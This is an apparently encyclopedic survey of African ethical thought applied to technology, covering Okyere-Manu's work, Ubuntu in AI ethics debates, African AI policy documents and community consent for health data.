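Okyere-Manu has defended some customs and criticised others. In *Cohabitation in Akan Culture of Ghana* (2015), she defended Akan marriage rites against the growing practice of living together unmarried. Using consequentialism, the theory that acts are right or wrong because of their results, she argued that cohabitation undermines rituals that bind and protect the partners. Three years later, she and Konyana criticised customs that harm women and girls. Both articles would fit the rule that a custom has authority when it protects the people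 who live under it and loses that authority when it harms them, though this rule is a reconstruction.

To apply the rule, a critic would have to say what a custom protects without merely restating it. This can easily go wrong, because knowing why people follow a custom is useful but does not show that they should. Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, describes a ritual for which people were chosen, most reportedly as volunteers who considered it a great honour. Colonial writers would have called it savage, while the anthropologist Dominique Zahan explained it by a belief that life and death are continuous. Hountondji objects that such explanations turn a worldview into an excuse for the "most unjustifiable customs".

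The critic would also have to find out whom each rule burdens, preferably by asking them. Manzini (2018), in *Menkiti's normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer*, argues that Menkiti's account of personhood marginalises queer and disabled people, and recommends rejecting it for a more inclusive one. A rule that sex must serve procreation burdens the same people. A community can raise its next generation without requiring every couple to contribute, so it could relax the rule and still largely achieve the rule's purpose. A rule requiring consent is much easier to justify, because it protects everyone and takes away nothing that anyone has a right to. Privacy shelters children, but it may also keep an abused wife from speaking.

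Amenga-Etego's account of marriage complicates the possible objection that criticism of heterosexual norms is itself an import. She argues that the stress on procreation raised heterosexual marriage above other types of marriage, which survived in a subordinate position, and she counts same-sex marriage among them. Gyekye (1997), in *Tradition and Modernity*, adds that an idea can arise from one culture's experience and still be universally valid. This applies to an argument for sexual equality as much as to an Akan proverb, so the origin of a criticism, like the origin of a robot, does not settle whether it should be accepted.

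If the rule is right, the case against sex robots depends less on procreation than on whether their users withdraw from other people or treat them worse. Surveys of doll owners would be a sensible way to start testing this.

### Human enhancement

In *The ethics of human enhancement technology and African philosophy*, Okyere-Manu and Morgan (2022) moved from machines that replace a human partner to technologies that alter human beings. The article appeared in *Filosofie & Praktijk*, and its subtitle describes the approach as intercultural.

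Other writers disagree about what African ethics implies for human enhancement. Metz holds that biotechnological enhancement is generally wrong, but *Metz on Enhancement*, a reply to his book on relational morality, argues that Metz's own theory gives good reasons to support it. If morality is about living well with others, a drug that made people more sympathetic would seem to be an improvement.

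Normative personhood complicates this. Gyekye writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that character comes from repeated action, so someone who became generous overnight by taking a pill would apparently not have earned the credit. But he also describes elders using proverbs and folktales to shape children's characters, which people don't regard as cheating. The children earn credit by going on to act generously, and a person who took the pill would have to do the same.

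## Ubuntu and artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Okyere-Manu wrote about robots and human enhancement before she took up AI as a whole. In *The Place of the African Relational and Moral Theory of Ubuntu*, Okyere-Manu (2023) addressed what she calls in the full title "the Global Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Discussion". Big data means collections of records so large that only computers can find patterns in them. By calling Ubuntu relational, she places it among the theories that make relationships between people central to morality.

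This question differs from the one she asked in 2021. She then used African values to judge the technology Africans imported, whereas here she asks whether a theory from Africa should be part of a debate about everyone's technology. Her subtitle, "Critical Reflections", could equally describe a complaint that the debate neglects Ubuntu or doubts about Ubuntu itself. Other writers have since made both arguments, though seldom in reply to her.

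### Segun on what corporate AI threatens

Samuel Segun, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town, makes an argument similar to Okyere-Manu's from 2021. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (Segun 2024), he writes that AI systems from the Global North spread the values of their home societies to African users. He thinks ethics is often an afterthought for companies because they adopt AI to cut costs, raise revenue and work more efficiently. He names two values at risk: communal relations, and human dignity based on personhood.

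Segun says the literature contains little or nothing about what AI means for African ethical values. He overlooks Okyere-Manu's 2021 collection, which included Metz's chapter on AI and utility. Segun's article is relevant to Okyere-Manu's question, but he cites neither her nor the collection, so it is not a response to her work.

African philosophers value communal relations for different reasons. Menkiti thought people should seek good relationships because that is how they become persons. Segun prefers Metz's view that such relationships are worth pursuing for their own sake. On this view, people should identify with each other, thinking of themselves as "we", and show solidarity by caring about each other's good.

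Segun describes two ways in which AI damages these relations. A product has "negative added values" when its developers concentrate on a business problem and inadvertently introduce something harmful. His examples include social media feeds that isolate their users, and hiring software that rejects good applicants who did not attend a famous university. A product has "absent values" when its developers leave out something that matters where people use it. In October 2020, for example, Nigerians posted pictures of police abuses on Facebook, whose software flagged the images as false and deleted them. Facebook had built the software to deal with disinformation after the 2016 American election.

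The Nigerian case supports the claim that a technology's origin can matter, since developers who knew Nigerian politics might well have foreseen the problem. The evidence about individualism is much weaker. Segun cites a survey in which Africans under 30 were more likely to go online than those over 50, but this does not show that what they see online changes their values. He also objects that technology companies pay Kenyans poor wages to label images for self-driving cars. This objection is about how companies pursue profit, and it would apply equally to a company in Nairobi.

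Segun bases dignity on a person's capacity to take part in relationships. He argues that facial recognition violates this dignity by treating people as measurements of their faces. As a result, the police may arrest the wrong person and cut him off from his family and friends. But a Kantian would also condemn a wrongful arrest, and Segun often uses Kant's own phrase when he complains that companies treat people merely as means.

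Segun's discussion of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows more clearly what a relational ethic adds. Critics usually object that the software is biased against Black defendants. Segun adds that a score built from past data leaves no room for forgiveness, reconciliation and restitution. This objection would hold even if the score were accurate and unbiased, because a prediction about the defendant does not show how to repair the relationships the crime damaged. A court could still use the score for one decision, such as bail, and pursue reconciliation separately.

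Segun's theory also has a consequence that Okyere-Manu would probably not welcome. Metz holds that a being can be party to a communal relationship merely by receiving other people's solidarity. Segun infers that care robots, robot nannies and "possibly sex robots" could enter the moral circle, the set of beings whose treatment matters morally, though he says an AI system's capacity to commune is not yet as robust as a human's. Even so, a relational ethic does not automatically favour human partners over machines. Anyone who wants it to has to explain why a relationship in which only one party cares is worth less.

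### Yilma's three questions about Ubuntu

Segun leaves the question of how developers could build African values into AI to later research. Many scholars think Ubuntu can help. In *The African value of Ubuntu*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2023) argue that Ubuntu could guide how people put general principles, such as justice and solidarity, into practice. They also see a symbolic benefit in using an idea from a region that gained little from earlier industrial revolutions.

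The legal scholar Kinfe Yilma doubts that Ubuntu is ready for a place in the global debate on AI ethics. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) starts from the common charge that AI ethics is epistemically unjust to Africans and asks whether Ubuntu could remedy this. Epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, includes giving people's knowledge less credit because of who they are. Yilma does not discuss Okyere-Manu, but his questions apply directly to anyone who wants to give Ubuntu a place in the debate.

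Yilma first asks whether Ubuntu has clear and coherent principles. He considers the list that Gwagwa and his co-authors offer (solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus) too generic. He finds a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights little better. It lists Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate items, although Ubuntu is itself communitarian, and adds freedom from domination and discrimination, which people value everywhere. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics refers to interconnected societies. One of its drafters says this clause was meant to accommodate Ubuntu, but also Buddhism and Taoism.

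Part of this criticism depends on Yilma's strict definition, under which a value is African only if it is unique to communities on the continent. Few worthwhile values would meet that definition. Metz's looser one would include solidarity. Yilma's complaint about vagueness is more serious, and it does not depend on the definition.

Yilma's second question is whether Ubuntu is clear enough to apply to AI. A developer who learns the Ubuntu maxim still does not know what to change in the software. He accepts that designers can build values into technology, but only once they know what the values require. He adds that people have used "Ubuntu" for a worldview, an ideology and a business philosophy, and that its meaning has shifted over time.

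One could make the same complaint about "fairness", which appears in nearly every Western guideline and also leaves developers without specific instructions. Researchers have had to work out competing definitions that a programmer can test. Ubuntu's supporters could do similar work, and Metz's example of a household robot that rescues its owner's mother first shows that an African value can yield a specific instruction. But that instruction comes from a more general principle about family and would be hard to derive from the Ubuntu maxim alone.

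The third question is whether Ubuntu represents a continent of 55 diverse countries. Yilma points out that even its supporters describe it as mainly southern African, and that Metz's account of African ethics leaves out the Arab north. He doubts that Ubuntu is well established even in South Africa. The interim constitution after apartheid mentioned it, but the current constitution does not, and South Africans have repeatedly attacked migrants from elsewhere in Africa.

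The attacks prove little, since people often violate norms they sincerely hold. A South African who condemned the violence might well appeal to Ubuntu. The point about geography is much harder to answer if the aim is a single ethic for the whole African Union. It matters less to someone who thinks, as Metz does, that a moral idea can be right even if not everyone shares it.

### What African governments have written

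Yilma also examined the AI strategies of Mauritius, Egypt, Ghana, Benin and Rwanda, the only African countries that had published one in English. This small sample leaves out much of the continent, including Algeria and Senegal, which had published theirs only in French.

Mauritius, the first of the four countries to publish a strategy, in 2018, wrote almost entirely about economic benefits and modelled its strategy mostly on Western ones. Egypt's 2019 strategy contained no ethical framework. Its 2023 charter added five principles found in Western guidelines, including fairness and transparency, and claimed that Egypt was the first Arab or African country to adhere to the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Ghana planned to circulate guidance from the OECD and UNESCO. Rwanda promised its own practical guidelines but had not issued them when Yilma wrote. None of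 the four mentions Ubuntu, although some scholars report that Ghanaians and Rwandans hold similar values.

Yilma finds an exception in Benin's 2023 strategy, under which the monitoring of AI should consider "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity, among other things. He associates several of these with Ubuntu but admits that the strategy never names it as their source. Benin's drafters may instead have copied people, planet, prosperity and peace from the preamble to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, where they are the first four of five headings, in the same order. If so, none of the five strategies draws on Ubuntu, which would make Yilma's case a little stronger.

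Advisers to the AU called in early 2024 for "defining African AI ethics", but they also urged member states to write UNESCO's recommendation into national law or policy. Under the AU's strategy, which foreign ministers adopted that July, ethical guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma considers this too casual to guide anyone. He thinks the word "respect" presents AI as a threat to African values without using those values to define what AI should be like. In his conclusion, he says that Benin's is the only national or continental initiative to refer to Ubuntu even by implication, but this contradicts his own account of the AU strategy.

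The AU's short definition is also contentious. It ranks the community above "individuality" and does not mention the individual rights that Gyekye defended, so a government that wanted to monitor dissidents with AI could quote it in support.

Yilma suggests that ethics was neglected partly because government ministries, mainly those responsible for digital affairs, led most of the drafting. He wants scholars and policymakers to define African ethics and work out how its principles apply to AI. A draft study for the African Commission, published in April 2025, again left defining African ethics to states and other "African stakeholders". Yilma observes that this wording seems to excuse the foreign companies that build most of the systems in dispute.

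### Whether Ubuntu changes the analysis

A review of the scholarly literature reached a similar conclusion a few months later. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), which the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab republished, describes a recurring pattern in these discussions. An author sets out a problem such as bias, introduces Ubuntu as the alternative to individualism, and says that it promotes care and solidarity, but never shows how it would lead to a different decision. Nyamnjoh (2025), a researcher at EthicsLab, likewise warns that uncritical use of Ubuntu risks tokenism. He would rather use it to shift power and question systemic inequities.

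The review is more hopeful than Yilma because it finds exceptions. One is work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu. They point out that mines and electronic waste sites, both part of the AI supply chain, often displace or harm women who farm and care for others in rural areas. Someone who calculated only AI's carbon emissions would miss this. The review does not mention Okyere-Manu, but she and Konyana made a related criticism of the Ubuntu maxim in 2018.

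Another response to Yilma's worries is to start from a single tradition. Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024), in *AI4people*, use the ethics of the Ga, who live mainly in and around Accra. At a Ga outdooring ceremony, the family brings a new baby out into the yard and an elder prays for blessings on the child and the community. Ammah and colleagues treat AI as the newcomer, compare the prayer with the principles of AI4People, a European initiative, and find a high degree of overlap. For example, they read "May it respect the world" as a demand that AI respect human rights, and the prayer that some survive so that others may come as a principle of sustainability.

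A prayer is much more specific than a maxim, but Ammah and colleagues were likely to find agreement because they began with the European principles and looked for lines to match them. A line about respect or prosperity can match almost any principle. It would be more informative to look for ideas in the prayer that the European list lacks. The prayer also includes a request that the child's relatives be able to provide for its needs. Applied to AI, this might mean that a hospital should not install a diagnostic system unless someone will pay to maintain it. That reading is a reconstruction, but it would at least give a hospital manager practical guidance.

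Starting from the Ga does not avoid Ubuntu altogether either, since Ammah and colleagues call Ubuntu central to the Ga ethos. Inusah (2025), in *Rethinking AI ethics through an Akan ontology*, starts instead from an Akan account of what exists and proposes an "ethics of becoming" for sustainable AI. Akan thought is better documented than most, but Wiredu and Gyekye disagreed about even whether personhood comes in degrees. Starting from a narrower tradition therefore makes it easier to say whose values are at issue, but it does not guarantee agreement about them. Ghana would also need rules that both Ga and Akan citizens could accept.

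An African approach to AI ethics could start from many ideas other than Ubuntu. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of writing on responsible AI, reports that scholars also overlook *ujamaa*, a socialist ideal of cooperative economics, and *umunna*, which concerns social and family ties. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, a published keynote address, warns that focusing only on Ubuntu hides African thinkers who wrote about mobility and encounters with strangers. Their work might suit AI, which crosses borders, better than an ethic based on village life does.

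### Consent to the use of health data

Afrika Techno Policy finds some of the most substantial uses of Ubuntu in work on consent and privacy. Suppose a hospital in Kumasi, Ghana, wants to give the records of 20,000 patients to a foreign company, which would train an AI model to predict which people with diabetes are likely to lose their sight. One patient, Abena, has to decide whether to let the company use her records.

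On the usual view, she decides whether her records are used, and her neighbours decide for themselves. Staff explain the project, she signs or refuses, and her signature makes the use legitimate.

A relational approach starts from the fact that Abena's records also concern other people. Diabetes runs in families, so her records may reveal something about her brothers. The model also learns from thousands of patients' records, and an insurer could later use it to raise prices for people in her district who never consented. Her consent cannot settle whether that is fair to them. *The Ubuntu Way*, an article on AI in health research, therefore derives from Ubuntu a duty to promote both the participant's welfare and the community's interest. It says Africans have often understood autonomy as respect for a person because she is part of a community.

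In practice, the hospital would have to consult patients and residents as a group before it approached Abena. They might insist that the company never sell the model to insurers and that the hospital get to use it for free. Some authors go further and propose a data commons, in which people govern the patients' records together as a shared resource. A longer consent form would not achieve these changes. Ubuntu is not the only way to reach them, and the review also mentions feminist ethics.

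The approach leaves open what happens when Abena and the group disagree. If she refuses and the group agrees, a rule requiring consent from both would protect her, though on Gyekye's view the group might be allowed to override her in an epidemic. If she agrees and the group refuses, the same rule would stop her from contributing to research that might save her sight. Gwagwa and colleagues favour a relational view of autonomy, in which the community helps a person to choose freely. This describes how Abena and her relatives could discuss the decision well, but does not settle whose choice should prevail if they still disagree.

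It is also unclear who belongs to the group. The group could be the hospital's diabetic patients, the residents of Kumasi, the Akan or all Ghanaians, and each would appoint a different committee. A committee of senior men might overlook a woman who fears her husband will learn of her HIV status from her file. For her, privacy from her community may matter more than privacy from a company abroad. Okyere-Manu's criticism of the male *umuntu* applies here as much as to marriage.

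Ugar, who replied directly to Okyere-Manu on sex robots, has also written about data. *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction* (Ugar, 2024) connects data extraction with relational moral theory and data colonialism, the idea that companies take data from poorer countries much as empires took land and minerals.

### Africa as a consumer and producer of AI in 2026

The 2021 argument began from the claim that Africans use much more new technology than they produce, which is probably still true of AI in 2026. At a Johannesburg summit in February, Mpho Primus of the University of Johannesburg said that Africa must choose between being a passive consumer of technology and designing its own future. According to *Africa must build its own AI future* (Khosa, 2026), she complained that African organisations feed local data into global cloud systems and outsiders take the profit. Foreign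 companies need no ships or ports, she said, "because we just upload it for them". *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, a 2026 systematic review, reports scholars' concern that Africans play little part in international AI regulation.

Africans also build AI. The University of South Africa (Unisa) chose the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate as a keynote speaker in May 2026. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a start-up that makes AI "for Africans by Africans", and is a chief investigator at Masakhane, which develops language technology for African languages. He also helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, a conference that supports African researchers in machine learning.

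The word "consumer" is also misleading because Africans supply a good deal of what goes into AI. Gwagwa and colleagues point to the Congolese cobalt in computer hardware and the African data that companies use to train AI, and Segun points to the Kenyans who label images. Yet Africans own few of the finished systems and have little say over how those systems work, which describes the problem better than a simple shortage of African inventions.

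Local ownership would solve part of the problem. Primus gives the example of the word "yes", which in several South African languages can express agreement, politeness or a wish to end the conversation. A developer who grew up with those languages is more likely to notice the difference. But she also wants African firms to pay more attention to data from burial societies and savings clubs, whose members may not have agreed to its use either, and a company in Johannesburg would need their consent as much as one in California.
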